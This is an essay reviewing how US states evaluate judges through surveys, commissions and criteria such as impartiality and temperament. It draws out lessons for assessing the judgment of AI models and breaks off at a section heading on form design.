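# Judicial performance evaluation as a precedent for measuring the judgment of AI models

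## How American states evaluate judges, and why that bears on AI models

In the United States, judicial performance evaluation (JPE) is the official rating of sitting judges' job performance. Raters assess qualities such as impartiality, legal knowledge and patience in the courtroom, and ignore which party won, so a judge can score well after an unpopular ruling. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of people who have dealt with the judge, chiefly lawyers. In the best-known programs, an evaluation commission of lawyers and lay members weighs that evidence and publishes a finding weeks or months before an election on whether to keep the judge.

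In *Judicial Performance Evaluation in the States* (2022), law professor Jordan Singer counts nearly twenty states that have run or tried an official program for evaluating judges since Alaska began in 1976. Singer wrote this history for the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System (IAALS), a research center at the University of Denver that has promoted these programs since 2006 and wants them to survive. IAALS is also the source of much of the available information about the field.

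### Merit selection and the retention ballot

The first evaluation programs began in states that choose judges by merit selection, a system proposed in the 1920s by a professor named Albert Kales. A nonpartisan commission screens applicants for an open judgeship and sends the governor a short list, and the governor appoints someone from it. After a period in office, the judge faces a retention election, in which voters decide yes or no, with no opposing candidate, whether the judge keeps the post. Missouri adopted the plan for some of its judges in 1940, and by 1980 many western states had followed.

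Arizona's history shows what reformers disliked about ordinary judicial elections. *Judicial Performance Review in Arizona* (Berch and Bass, 2014) describes six decades of elections that were rarely competitive. Governors filled vacancies that arose between elections, and their appointees then ran as incumbents. Incumbents lost only 10 of 215 races between 1958 and 1972. More than half of the candidates had no opponent. In 1974 voters adopted merit selection for the appellate courts and the trial courts of the largest counties. Arizona's trial judges now face a retention vote every four years and its appellate judges every six. They need a simple majority to stay in office, while judges in Illinois need 60%.

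A retention ballot gives voters almost no information about a judge. It shows no party label and no rival. Utah had 57 judges on its ballots in 2026, near the end of the list, and Colorado had 123. Utah does not allow its judges to campaign, Schreifels (2026) notes in *How voters can learn about the 57 judges on Utah's ballots*. Singer writes that, without help, people ask a lawyer they know, guess from the judge's apparent gender or ethnicity, vote at random or skip the question. Nearly every judge wins. Berch and Bass cite a count of 56 defeats nationwide between 1964 and 2006. Nobody can tell from the vote totals whether judges win because they are competent or because voters tick "yes" by default.

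### Informing voters and improving judges

JPE is partly a response to that ignorance. But every state program also aims to help judges improve, and the two aims are in tension. A judge who wants to improve has reason to admit weaknesses, but also has reason to keep quiet about them if the admissions may reach voters. In *Recommendations for Modernizing Judicial Performance Evaluation*, the newest general account of the field, Kalil (2025) reports that several judges would find feedback more helpful if it came privately and with mentoring.

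Arizona has dealt with this by keeping its efforts to help judges improve separate from its public evaluations. According to Berch and Bass, a team of one judge, one lawyer and one member of the public reviews the survey results and self-assessment with the judge being evaluated, and together they draw up an improvement plan. The commission that issues the public finding sees nothing from those meetings. (Berch has an insider's view, having served on the Arizona Supreme Court, which appoints the commission.) In Colorado, the commissions read the self-evaluations, and some judges there told IAALS in 2008 that they hesitated to answer honestly.

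Some states avoid the conflict by telling the public nothing about individual judges. Kauffman (2024), the chief executive of IAALS, sorts the programs by who receives the results. Alaska gives them to voters, and Virginia gives them to the legislators who decide on reappointment. In Idaho and Massachusetts, only the judge and a few court officials see them.

Judges see more benefit to themselves than to the public. IAALS surveyed 658 judges in eight states in late 2021 and early 2022, and 72% agreed that the process had helped their professional development, while 33% agreed that it helped the public understand their work. Polls of voters give some support to the second figure. Of Coloradans who voted in 2018, 53% knew that the state evaluated judges and 8% had visited the commission's website. The website figure understates readership because the state also sends every voter a booklet with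 the findings. In a 2020 Utah poll, 62% knew that evaluations existed and 22% remembered hearing or seeing anything about them in the six weeks before the election.

An evaluation program can have an effect even if voters read little of what it publishes. Utah's Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission (JPEC) shows judges their ratings months before it publishes them, and FOX 13's *Utah voters face long list of judges on the ballot* reports that a judge with a poor rating will often decide not to run. Among those who do run, JPEC's *2023 Report to the Community* (2023) plots each judge's score against the vote and finds that lower scores go with fewer "yes" votes. This correlation suggests that the evaluations influence voters, but a judge with a bad local reputation might get both a low score and fewer "yes" votes even if no voter read the evaluation.

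### The spread of the programs and their loss of momentum

Alaska's legislature authorized the first evaluations in 1976, and other states with retention elections, mostly in the Mountain West, copied the idea. In 1985 the American Bar Association (ABA) endorsed it and issued guidelines whose criteria largely matched what the early states were already doing. The ABA revised the guidelines in 2005 and developed model surveys that drew more on social science. By 2006 nineteen states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia had official programs. Bar associations, newspapers or similar bodies ran private programs in fourteen other states.

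The 2010 elections seemed to vindicate evaluation programs. Activists tried to unseat supreme court justices in Alaska, Colorado and Kansas, in each case over a single ruling. The justices all had strong evaluations and won comfortably. In Iowa, which had no program, three justices lost after a similar campaign. Singer does not claim that a program would have saved them, and he is right not to, because four states in one year are weak evidence.

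Then the programs began to close. The Kansas legislature defunded its program in 2011, the year after its justices kept their seats. Tennessee let its program lapse in 2014, and the North Carolina Bar stopped paying for its own in 2019. Florida's ended in 2020 after lawyers effectively refused to take part because they feared their survey answers would not stay anonymous. Only Idaho has formally adopted a new program since 2011, and by 2022 Singer counted sixteen states with programs. There is still demand for the information, at least in Kansas, where a county bar association now compiles evaluations of its local judges, according to KCUR's *Kansas judge retention elections* (2026).

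Singer blames judges' suspicion that the surveys are biased against women and minorities, some state legislators' belief that lawyers use the process to protect judges, and the public's declining trust in expert commissions. IAALS's *The Future of Judicial Performance Evaluation*, a summary of meetings with judges, lawyers and commissioners in 2023, adds low survey response and the use of evaluations to punish unpopular rulings. The participants still wanted to keep the programs.

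Arizona's November 2026 election gave defenders of JPE more to worry about. Voters removed three judges by margins of under three points after groups on both the right and the left campaigned against them, according to KJZZ's *Should Arizona change how voters elect judges?* (2026). The chair of the state's review commission said the three had no real performance issues, although opponents of one had pointed to his low scores from the commission. The chief justice called the system "broken". Voters seem attached to it, though, since 77.7% of them rejected a 2024 proposal to hold retention votes only on judges who had failed the performance standards.

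### What the commissions look at

Every official state program uses the five criteria the ABA set out in 1985: legal knowledge, impartiality, clear communication, judicial temperament (a judge's patience, courtesy and self-control in dealing with people) and administrative capacity. A few states add service to the community. Every program also surveys lawyers who have recently appeared before the judge. Depending on the state, commissions may also use courtroom visits, samples of written opinions, an interview with the judge, the judge's self-evaluation, public comments, or data on how quickly the judge handles cases.

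Alaska, Colorado, Utah and Arizona all evaluate judges for retention elections, but their programs differ a good deal. Most of the membership figures below come from IAALS's *Overview of Official Judicial Performance Evaluation Programs*, which Singer reprinted in 2022. Utah State Bar's *How Utah Judges Are Selected* is the source for who appoints Utah's commission. The survey groups come from the Alaska Judicial Council's *Retention Evaluation Procedures*, Colorado Politics' *3 Colorado judges receive unfavorable retention recommendation* (2026), Utah's commission (JPEC, 2025) and, for Arizona, Riley's *Judicial review process begins ahead of 2026 retention elections* (2025).

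| State | Who evaluates | Whom they survey | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Judicial Council: the chief justice, three lawyers, three members of the public | Lawyers, police and probation officers, child-welfare professionals, jurors, court employees | A recommendation on each judge, with survey ratings, in a pamphlet for every voter household and online |
| Colorado | A statewide commission for appellate judges; local commissions of four lawyers and six members of the public for trial judges | Lawyers, litigants, jurors, other judges | A written narrative on each judge and a finding on whether the judge meets standards, in a booklet for all voters and online |
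| Utah | One commission of 13, with appointees of the governor, the supreme court and legislative leaders | Lawyers, court staff, jurors and others who regularly appear in court | Scores, summaries and a finding on minimum standards, online |
| Arizona | One commission of 34, mostly members of the public, with up to six lawyers and seven judges; the supreme court appoints them all | Lawyers, litigants, witnesses, victims, jurors, court staff | "Meets" or "does not meet" standards, in a voter pamphlet and online; mid-term reviews stay confidential |

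All four say that they evaluate conduct and not case outcomes, but Alaska's council also checks how often higher courts affirm a trial judge's decisions, which comes close to asking whether the judge got the law right. The council interprets this figure cautiously, because a judge with 6,000 family cases in a year may well have more reversals than one with 1,000 criminal and civil cases, regardless of ability. Utah may be moving in the same direction, since the Utah Legislature's *Judicial Performance Evaluation Amendments* (2026) require the state's commission to study reversals on appeal.

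### Reliability, halo and discriminant validity

Any of these commissions can score a judge's impartiality, but the score may not measure impartiality. The terms for discussing this problem are easier to learn from a more familiar example, such as a hotel's feedback card.

Suppose the card asks guests to rate cleanliness, quiet, breakfast and staff out of ten. *Reliability* is how far a score would stay the same with other raters or other questions. If forty guests in March give the hotel an average of 8.1 for quiet, and forty different guests in April give it 8.0, the score looks reliable. If only four guests fill in the card each month, one light sleeper who gives a 4 where the others give an 8 lowers the average by a point.

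Suppose the receptionist is charming, and guests who liked her give nines for everything on the card, including quiet in rooms that face a tram line. This is the *halo effect*, in which one overall impression sets a rater's scores on every separate quality. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that scores meant to measure different qualities do measure different things. The hotelier would have this evidence if guests on the tram side gave lower scores for quiet but not for breakfast. If the four scores always rise and fall together, the card has probably measured only how much people enjoyed their stay.

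Consistent ratings can still be distorted by the halo effect. If guests rate a hotel as quieter than it is because they like the receptionist, the score for quiet will be inflated by the same amount every month, and its consistency will make it look more trustworthy.

Alaska's lawyers return about 25% of the surveys they receive about judges, a typical rate according to Singer. Kalil reports the worry that when few people respond, a handful of comments can skew a judge's results. Some states have also come to doubt survey statements such as "The judge treats everyone in the courtroom fairly". Singer describes the concern that agreement with a series of such statements reflects a general "judginess" and reveals little about fairness in particular.

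### From judges to AI models

Companies that develop AI models have recently created a similar problem for themselves. Several now publish a *character document*, a statement of how their model should behave and weigh values, under a name such as "constitution" or "model specification". In these documents, the companies ask the model to use good judgment where no rule settles the case, so someone has to assess whether it does.

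Judges decide cases on which reasonable people disagree about the right result, so a state that scored them on results would have had to take a side in every dispute. The states instead tried to score *role virtues*, the qualities of character that make someone good in a particular office. To do this, they had to work out whom to ask, what to ask them and how far to believe the answers. Someone evaluating how well an AI model handles a contested moral or political question often has no agreed answer to score against either.

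The comparison between judges and models has limits. Voters do not decide whether to retain a model, and the same lawyers do not watch it in a courtroom for years. An evaluator can also ask a model a thousand slight variations of one question, which no commission can do with a judge. Some of the difficulties the states ran into may therefore be easier to solve for models, and others may be harder. Both kinds of evaluation still raise the question of whether and how anyone can measure qualities of character in a role.

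## Turning a judge's virtues into things a rater can observe

Before lawyers can rate a judge's impartiality in a survey, somebody has to turn the word into statements they can answer from experience. The states start from the ABA's criteria, each program writes its own definitions, and the survey's designers then write statements to fit those definitions. These statements usually leave out part of the original virtue.

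### From guideline to survey statement

The 2005 revision of the ABA's guidelines, which Singer quotes, groups impartiality with integrity. A judge who has both avoids impropriety and the appearance of it. She treats everyone with dignity and respect, favors nobody for reasons such as race, sex or income, and gives each person individual consideration. She considers both sides before deciding, keeps an open mind, and follows the law and the facts regardless of who the parties and their lawyers are. She can also make difficult or unpopular decisions, though that sounds more like courage than impartiality. People in the courtroom can see whether she treats them with respect, but they cannot see whether she keeps an open mind.

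Utah's commission wrote its own definition under the heading "integrity". *Judicial Performance Evaluation in Utah* (Gill and Oganesyan, 2015) prints it next to the statements from the state's 2012 and 2014 surveys. The definition has separate entries for "freedom from personal bias" and "impartiality of actions", so it distinguishes what a judge feels from what a judge does. Utah asked people to score the judge on each statement from 1 ("inadequate") to 5 ("outstanding"). One statement in 2012 was "The judge was fair and impartial", which left raters to decide what counted as fair and impartial. The 2014 survey dropped it, and the nearest replacement was that the judge "treats all courtroom participants with equal respect".

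The new statement is a *behaviour-based item*, a survey question about conduct the respondent could have seen rather than a general trait. The ABA recommends such items. This one is easier to answer than the one it replaced, but it is also narrower, because a judge can be equally courteous to the prosecutor and the defendant and still believe the police officer every time.

Temperament lost more when it was turned into things a rater can observe. The ABA includes patience, courtesy, self-control, dignity and compassion in this "elusive quality", and its guideline also covers whether the judge deals well with people who have no lawyer. Utah had no heading for temperament. The closest was "preparation, attentiveness, dignity, and control over proceedings", under which the commission listed courtesy to everyone and willingness to hear every person with a legal interest in the case. The 2014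 statements based on this were that the judge's interactions are "professional and constructive", that the judge gives the parties "a meaningful opportunity to be heard", and that the judge respects people's time and expense.

None of the statements in either year mentions patience or self-control. Patience appeared in another part of the survey, a list of ten flattering and nine unflattering adjectives from which respondents picked those that best described the judge. The list included "patient", "calm" and "polite", as well as "impatient", "rude" and "cantankerous". Utah therefore covered the core of judicial temperament only by asking respondents to choose traits rather than report specific acts.

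The ABA's categories also overlap before anyone writes a question, because respect belongs to impartiality and courtesy to temperament. When Gill and Oganesyan matched Utah's 2012 statements to the ABA's categories, they put "treats all attorneys with equal courtesy and respect" under impartiality and a statement about courtesy toward attorneys, staff and litigants under temperament. A rater would have to be careful to keep those apart, and the categories were hard to distinguish in their data.

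The ABA's remaining criteria give raters more that they can observe. Legal ability covers legal reasoning, knowledge of the law and of the rules of procedure and evidence, and keeping up with changes in them. Communication covers clear, logical speech and writing, and the ABA's commentary adds the effect of tone of voice, facial expression, eye contact and posture. Administrative capacity has the longest list, which includes punctuality, prompt decisions, the use of settlement conferences, the recruitment of court staff from a diverse pool of applicants, and the removal of physical and language barriers. Raters can easily observe whether a judge "convenes court without undue delay", in Utah's 2014 wording.

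### What a rater can see, infer or never learn

Utah's statements differ a good deal in what they require of the person answering. The nine below are sorted by the evidence a lawyer in the courtroom has for answering each one.

| The lawyer can... | Utah's statement | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| see it | "treats all courtroom participants with equal respect" (2014) | How the judge speaks to each person |
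| see it | "appears to consider both sides of an argument before rendering a decision" (2012) | Questions to each side, and reasons that answer both |
| see it | "convenes court without undue delay" (2014) | The clock |
| only infer it | "personal life or beliefs do not impair his or her judicial performance" (2014) | Rulings and remarks, read for a motive |
| only infer it | "is willing to make difficult or unpopular decisions" (2012) | Rulings, and a guess at what they cost the judge |
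| only infer it | "only considers evidence in the record" (2012 and 2014) | The reasons the judge gives |
| not know it | "avoids improper ex parte communications" (2012) | Nothing, unless someone talks |
| not know it | "personal life does not impair his or her judicial performance" (2012) | Gossip |
| not know it | "maintains diligent work habits" (2012 and 2014) | Little; court staff see more |

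Even visible conduct can be hard to rate. Rating "equal" respect requires a comparison, and a lawyer who appears once before a judge sees how the judge treats two lawyers and perhaps three other people. If the judge is short with public defenders and warm with prosecutors, only someone who sits through many hearings will notice. People who are often in court are therefore better placed to rate equal respect, which is one reason some states also send trained observers.

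The ABA's criterion is that a judge considers both sides of an argument, but Utah asked whether the judge appears to. A judge who made up his mind the night before, but asks each lawyer a decent question and answers both in his ruling, will score well. Appearing fair still has value to a losing party, who sees the judge engage with her argument, and the ABA holds that both the appearance and the quality of fairness are essential. But the score no longer measures whether the judge's mind was open.

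Statements about a judge's private beliefs are relevant, but the rater can't observe those beliefs directly. A lawyer who suspects that a judge's religion or politics shaped a ruling has usually started from the ruling, found it hard to explain, and inferred a motive. Lawyers who won the same motion are unlikely to look for one. A question about bias can therefore let case outcomes influence the evaluation through the rater's guess about motive.

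*Ex parte* communications are contacts between a judge and one side of a case without the other side present. Most lawyers cannot rate a judge on these, because the excluded lawyer does not hear of the conversation and the lawyer who took part has a strong reason to keep quiet. A high score means that the respondent has heard no rumors or likes the judge. Utah dropped its survey statement about these contacts in 2014, when it cut the survey from 58 questions to 29, but it kept a question about the judge's personal life or beliefs.

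Evaluation programs are poorly suited to finding secret misconduct. IAALS's *Shared Expectations* (2006) treats a judge's compliance with codes of ethics as a separate subject from performance, although Utah includes such compliance among its criteria. Disciplinary records offer little check on what raters cannot see, because they are nearly empty. Gill and Oganesyan looked for official reprimands among the 71 judges Utah evaluated in 2012 and 2014 and found one, from years earlier.

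### Why the programs rate process

IAALS begins its argument for evaluating judges on process with a September 2006 *Boston Globe* criticism of Francis Darigan, a Rhode Island judge who had accepted a lenient plea deal for two defendants in a manslaughter case. The newspaper said he owed the public an explanation. A judge can give one without changing the ruling, and IAALS contrasts this request with the demand from voters elsewhere that rulings match public opinion. It says evaluators should ask whether a judge treated the parties fairly, reached a decision that existing law supports, and explained it clearly.

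Part of the reason is that judges have to apply laws other people made, including unpopular ones, while voters can fairly hold legislators to the policies they backed. IAALS adds that people should accept "a certain range of outcomes" in a case, as long as the judge reached the decision by legitimate principles. Two competent judges may give the same offender different sentences without either making a mistake.

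The other reason is that a party who thinks the judge got the law wrong can already appeal to a higher court, whose judges study the record, hear from both sides and can reverse the decision. Survey respondents are much less able to correct errors, since many of them were paid to argue one side, and their low scores, even if deserved, would change nothing for the losing party. The ABA accordingly tells evaluators "to disregard their personal feelings about a judge's decisions".

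Judges also worry that ratings could influence rulings. In a survey from the 1990s that Gill and Oganesyan describe, half of the Utah judges interviewed thought that evaluation undermined their independence, but only 5.9% said that it affected their sentencing. The true share may be higher, since few judges would want to admit that they consider their ratings when sentencing.

An IAALS task force recommended in 2012 that commissions read at least five opinions by each appellate judge, ideally including a dissent or a concurrence, with more than one reviewer for each. It said reviewers should assess clarity, structure and how well the judge explains the legal conclusion, but not the conclusion itself.

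In practice, process and outcome are hard to separate, starting with legal ability. A judge who patiently and clearly explains a rule that the legislature repealed five years ago is a bad judge, but a rater needs some view of what the law is to know that. IAALS's own test includes whether existing law supports the decision. Utah's criteria include "the issuance of legally sound decisions", and its 2012 survey asked whether the judge "makes sound rulings" and whether the judge's sentencing "fits the offenses".

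A ruling could defensibly be called sound if it falls within the range that a competent judge could reach, but the statement "makes sound rulings" doesn't require raters to use that definition. A prosecutor who thinks a judge's sentences are too light can in good conscience give the judge a low rating on it, and a disagreement about sentencing policy is then scored as a defect in legal skill. The question about sentences is worse because it directly prompts raters to express that disagreement.

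Utah removed both in 2014. It also changed "follows legal precedent" to "follows legal precedent or clearly explains departures from precedent". The new wording is good because it lets a judge depart from an earlier case, and a rater can read the decision to check whether it clearly explains the departure. But the 2014 survey still asked whether the judge "makes appropriate findings of fact", so raters still had to judge correctness.

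### How Illinois judges describe excellence

In Illinois, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a research organization that serves the state courts, became the first to systematically ask judges what makes a good judge. *Elements of Judicial Excellence* (Elek, Rottman and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in detail.

Illinois first defined nine kinds of judicial assignment, such as family cases, jury trials and bond hearings. The chief judges of 20 of the state's 24 circuits then nominated 140 of its more than 900 trial judges as examples of excellence in one or more of these assignments, and 103 took part in the study. In early 2016, researchers interviewed 81 of them for about an hour each, asking some questions directly (what does a judge in this assignment need to know?) and some indirectly (describe a difficult situation that you handled well, or wish you had handled differently).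 Several coders sorted the answers into themes and checked the sorting. Four groups, totaling 24 judges, each spent a full day criticizing the draft, and the researchers revised it. Finally, 72 of the interviewees rated how important each of its elements was to doing the job well.

The result was nine elements in three clusters. As a member of the court community, a judge needs ethics and integrity, engagement, and well-being. As a decision-maker, a judge needs knowledge of the law and justice system, critical thinking, and self-knowledge and self-control. As a leader of the court process, a judge manages the case, builds respect and understanding, and helps the parties reach a resolution.

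The team scored importance by giving three points for each answer of "very important", two for "important" and one for "somewhat important", for a maximum of 216 per element. Ethics and legal knowledge tied at 197, self-knowledge and self-control got 181, and well-being came last with 146. The high totals mean little by themselves, since judges will call almost any good quality important. When asked to pick a top three, 36% of the judges put ethics first and 90% left engagement out, which separated the elements better than the totals did.

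Judges told the interviewers that managing emotion and being aware of what influences a decision were among the most important parts of the work, and that their colleagues varied widely in both. These skills are temperament and impartiality as the judge experiences them. The definition of self-knowledge includes understanding how one's own values and mental state can affect decisions, and having strategies for dealing with bias. A lawyer in the courtroom cannot rate this self-knowledge, because a judge whose strategy works shows no bias for the lawyer to see.

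That may explain why the NCSC repeatedly warns against using the framework to decide whether a judge stays in office. It is a guide for training and mentoring, where a judge can think about her own reactions in private. The evidence would not support using it for retention decisions anyway. The researchers heard only from judges whom other judges admired, so they cannot say which elements distinguish good judges from average or poor ones. Elek and colleagues also caution that what judges think a good judge should do may differ from what improves outcomes such as public perceptions of fairness. Still, the researchers concluded that existing models of performance are too narrow, and IAALS has since recommended that states update their criteria to fit judges' changing roles.

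### Counting output instead

Because virtues are awkward to put into words, one option is to count something instead. Two law professors, Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati, proposed this for choosing justices of the US Supreme Court. In *Who Would Win a Tournament of Judges* (2003), they explained that they were frustrated because both sides in every appointment fight called their candidate the most meritorious but hardly ever discussed what merit was.

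In *A Tournament of Judges* (2004), Choi and Gulati proposed a contest among federal appellate judges with a seat on the Supreme Court as the prize. They suggested counting how many opinions a judge publishes, how often other courts, the Supreme Court and academics cite them, how often the judge dissents, and how fast the judge disposes of cases. A president could still pass over the winner, but the public would then have better reason to suspect politics. The contest would also give sitting judges a reason to work harder. In *Choosing the Next Supreme Court Justice* (2004), they ranked actual judges over a common period on productivity, opinion quality and independence, and conceded that the measures were "not perfect". According to Taha's *Information and the Selection of Judges* (2005), the proposal caused a "furor" and led to a law review symposium.

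The legal philosopher Lawrence Solum agreed that judges should be chosen on merit but thought the contest would select for something else. A judge can collect citations by luck, for instance by drawing a case on a question that many later courts face. She can also collect them by being original, which is a virtue in a scholar but often a vice in a judge, whose job is to apply the law. Counting published opinions rewards judges who churn them out. Solum also argued that once judges knew the rules, they would change their behavior to score well, so the winners might be worse than judges picked without a contest.

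Solum thinks the counts leave out justice and, above all, practical wisdom, which he calls by the Greek term *phronesis*. A judge with practical wisdom can tell which of many facts matters in a case and when a rule that usually serves justice would lead to an unjust result, but these abilities have no obvious unit of measurement.

### Does the objection reach behavior-based ratings?

Solum's reply was about output counts, and his point about luck does not apply well to ratings of courtroom behavior. An appellate judge cannot choose which appeals are filed. Whether a trial judge lets a witness finish a sentence depends much less on the docket, though a crowded docket will test any judge's patience.

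An opinion count is a stand-in for good judging, so a judge can game it without judging any better. If she starts being courteous to defendants to raise her ratings, the defendants still get the courtesy. But ratings can be skewed because lawyers are the main raters and have interests of their own. In the 1990s survey, Utah's judges complained that evaluation was a popularity contest in which "nice" judges scored well. Utah's 2012 survey included the statement that the judge "holds attorneys accountable for inappropriate conduct", and attorneys who had been held accountable may have been less impartial in responding to it.

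The harder problem is that many virtues lie between two faults. On the classical account, courage lies between cowardice and recklessness, and Singer describes temperament the same way, as "firm but fair, patient but not dilatory, kind but not overwrought". A rating scale runs in only one direction, so a judge who enjoys defying opinion and looks for chances to do it could earn an "outstanding" for being "willing to make difficult or unpopular decisions".

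Utah's drafters dealt with this by adding qualifiers. The judge "appropriately enforces deadlines", "reasonably accommodates changing technology" and explains decisions "when appropriate". At least ten of the 2012 statements contain a qualifier of this sort. Without them, the statements would be easy to check but wrong, since a good judge does not enforce every deadline. But the qualifiers require the rater to decide what was appropriate, which takes some of the practical wisdom that the survey is meant to detect. So a form of Solum's objection applies to behavior-based ratings too, because they can register wisdom only as far as the raters have enough of it to recognize it.

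How much ratings need to capture wisdom depends on their use. Picking one judge in the country for promotion means finding the wisest, which surveys about courtesy will not do. Retention programs mostly check whether a judge meets a standard, which is closer to screening for vices. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Virtue Jurisprudence* (2004), Solum's introduction to his theory, also starts with vices, from the uncontroversial idea that the worst of them are inconsistent with good judging. Lawyers who see a judge every month can report that he is habitually rude, late or one-sided, but they are much less likely to catch a corrupt judge with good manners. In 2006, IAALS proposed also comparing judges with one another, rather than only against fixed benchmarks. Wisdom would matter most in comparisons near the top of the scale.

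A judge's written decisions, where the judge has to explain why one fact mattered and another did not, are probably the best evidence of practical wisdom. Commissions that follow the IAALS task force read these decisions, but their reviewers may assess only how clearly a judge explains a conclusion, so they cannot give credit for a wise one. The states accept this limit because it also stops reviewers from marking a judge down for an unpopular conclusion.

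## Choosing whom to survey and what to ask

A survey question that suits one respondent can be useless for another. A juror can say whether the judge paid attention during a trial but cannot tell whether the judge applied the rules of evidence correctly. A lawyer can answer both questions, but may be biased by a recent loss before that judge. An evaluation program therefore has to choose its respondents before it can settle on its questions.

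### What each group can tell a commission

Utah's commission, JPEC, gives each group of respondents its own form. For trial judges, there are 29 statements for lawyers, 18 for court staff and nine for jurors. Only lawyers see the statements about precedent and findings of fact, because state law lets nobody else rate a judge's legal ability. Jurors rate what they can see from the jury box, such as whether the judge "appears to pay attention to what goes on in court".

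The table below compares five groups. Its last column gives the share of judges in the eight-state IAALS survey who called each group's answers helpful for understanding and improving their own work as judges (Kalil, Cornett and Swearingen, 2024, *National Perspectives on Judicial Performance Evaluation*).

| Group | What it sees | What may sway it | What it misses | Judges who find its surveys helpful |
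|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Many hearings before the same judge, and the legal reasoning | Motions won and lost; fear of retaliation | How a hearing feels to someone who does not know the procedure | 84% |
| Jurors | One trial from start to finish | Sympathy for one side | The law, and everything that happens without a jury | 95% |
| Litigants | Their own case | The result | How the judge treats other people | 73% |
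| Court staff | The judge's daily habits, on and off the bench | Having to work with the judge | Whether the decisions are legally sound | 91% |
| Other judges | Written decisions, and conduct among colleagues | Loyalty, or rivalry | Most of what happens in the courtroom | Not asked |

Lawyers know the most about judging, but judges found surveys of lawyers less helpful than surveys of jurors and court staff. Some judges did single out lawyers' feedback as the most helpful. The answers that judges find helpful need not be the most accurate, since criticism is easier to take from a juror with no stake in the case than from a lawyer who lost it. Lawyers and lay people also give different scores.

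Few cases reach a jury, so surveys collect few juror responses about each judge. Utah's 2022 evaluations drew 3,406 responses from lawyers, 825 from other professionals who work with the courts and 167 from jurors. The state's Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission completed reports on 72 judges in that cycle, so each judge received an average of about two responses from jurors and 47 from lawyers.

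Several judges told Kalil and colleagues that they would like more feedback from other judges, who understand the job and are unlikely to have ulterior motives. The second reason is doubtful, because judges who share a courthouse have good reason to be kind to each other, especially if they will rate each other in turn. Retired judges have less at stake. Virginia surveys its trial judges about its appellate judges. Trial judges know whether an appellate opinion gives them usable guidance, but some of them will be rating judges who reversed them.

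Alaska asks child-welfare professionals to rate only judges who hear child-welfare cases, and it gives a more detailed questionnaire to lawyers with in-depth experience of a judge in a particular case, according to the appendices of IAALS's *National Perspectives on Judicial Performance Evaluation*.

### How lawyers and the public weigh fairness

Lay people would add little to a survey if they cared about the same things as lawyers and merely knew less. *Thinking about Judges and Judicial Performance* (Rottman and Tyler, 2014) uses a 2005 survey of 2,414 California residents and 502 California lawyers to compare which beliefs about the courts best predict trust in them in each group.

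One of these beliefs was about *procedural fairness*, which is how fairly people are treated while a decision is made. It includes neutrality, respect, voice (a chance to tell one's side) and the trustworthiness of the person deciding. Another was about whether the courts' outcomes are fair, and a third, performance, was about practical matters such as timeliness.

Rottman and Tyler used multiple regression to estimate how strongly each belief goes with trust when the other beliefs are held constant. Each estimate is a beta weight, and a weight of 0.5 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on that belief tend to score half a standard deviation higher on trust.

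| Belief about the courts | Weight for the public | Weight for lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures are fair | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Outcomes are fair | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Performance is good | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Fair procedure counted more than twice as much as fair outcomes for the public, while the two counted about equally for lawyers. The groups also differed over what makes a procedure fair. Whether judges treat people with respect predicted the public's trust (0.18), but its weight for lawyers (0.06) was too small to distinguish from chance. Lawyers' trust depended more on whether judges protect rights (0.20) and listen carefully (0.17). A judge who is curt but protects everyone's rights might therefore do well in a survey of lawyers and badly in a survey of their clients.

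Lawyers who seldom dealt with the courts resembled the public, with weights of 0.41 for procedure and 0.18 for outcomes. Among highly involved lawyers, the weights were 0.33 and 0.34. Evaluation programs mostly survey highly involved lawyers because these lawyers know the judges, but they are also the group least like the public.

The weights also differed within the public. Among people who had been to criminal court, procedure had a weight of 0.63 and outcomes almost none. Among those who had been to civil court, where money is often at stake, outcomes had a slightly higher weight (0.38) than procedure (0.35).

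These findings are a limited guide to rating judges. The survey was about "the courts in your community", not a particular judge, although Rottman and Tyler cite other studies in which people assessed their own judge in much the same way. Each person also reported trust and perceived fairness in the same interview. Someone who already trusts the courts may call them fair for that reason, which is the halo effect again. This probably inflates the weights for both groups, so the difference between lawyers and the public is better evidence than the size of any one weight. Rottman and Tyler also advocate procedural fairness and helped found a website to promote it in courts.

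### Reaching people without lawyers

Litigants are best placed to report whether a judge treated them with respect and let them be heard, but they are the hardest to survey. Kalil notes that at least one side has no lawyer in more than 70% of civil cases, and says that programs still collect few of these litigants' views.

Litigants are harder to survey than lawyers. The bar can email lawyers, who also return to the same courtroom, while a litigant may come once, leave no email address and have no professional reason to answer. Kalil recommends that programs work with court administrators to collect email addresses and mobile numbers.

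Timing is harder to get right. A litigant whose case is still open may worry that a critical answer, or a refusal to answer, will affect the result, so Kalil recommends surveying people without lawyers when the case ends. One side has usually just lost by then, and waiting lets tempers cool, but memories fade and people lose interest. Utah law sets a limit of 30 days after the case closes for everyone except lawyers and court staff, whom the commission's contractor may survey at any time.

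In 1995, Hennepin County, Minnesota, which includes Minneapolis, began offering its judges voluntary evaluations based on short surveys. Court researchers give the surveys to litigants, lawyers and others after they have dealt with the judge. People rate their agreement with each statement on a nine-point scale. Rottman and Tyler's examples include that the judge "listened carefully to what I (or my lawyer) had to say" and "I understand what is required of me in order to comply" with the decision. Only litigants can say whether they understand what is required of them, and this matters to the court because it wants people to follow its orders.

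In 2023, JPEC announced a pilot survey of people without lawyers. It planned to put a standing survey kiosk in selected courtrooms and to offer an online survey to those without lawyers who used MyCase, the Utah courts' online system, and opted in. It also planned to study other ways of collecting valid information from litigants.

A kiosk in the courtroom reaches people before they leave, but the judge may be sitting a few yards away, and some respondents will have another hearing to come. The online survey gives more privacy but reaches only those who use the system and volunteer. *Litigant Empowerment Through Choice*, a National Center for State Courts study of remote and in-person hearings, uses a similar mix, with an iPad at the back of the courtroom and email for people who appear remotely.

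Kalil reported in 2025 that kiosks and QR codes had produced mixed results across the states. Utah's survey law, in FindLaw's January 2025 text, still required responses only from lawyers, jurors and court staff, though the commission can add other groups by rule. For some justice court judges, Utah uses a simpler method that doesn't require addresses, surveying people outside the courtroom, including litigants.

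### Designing the form

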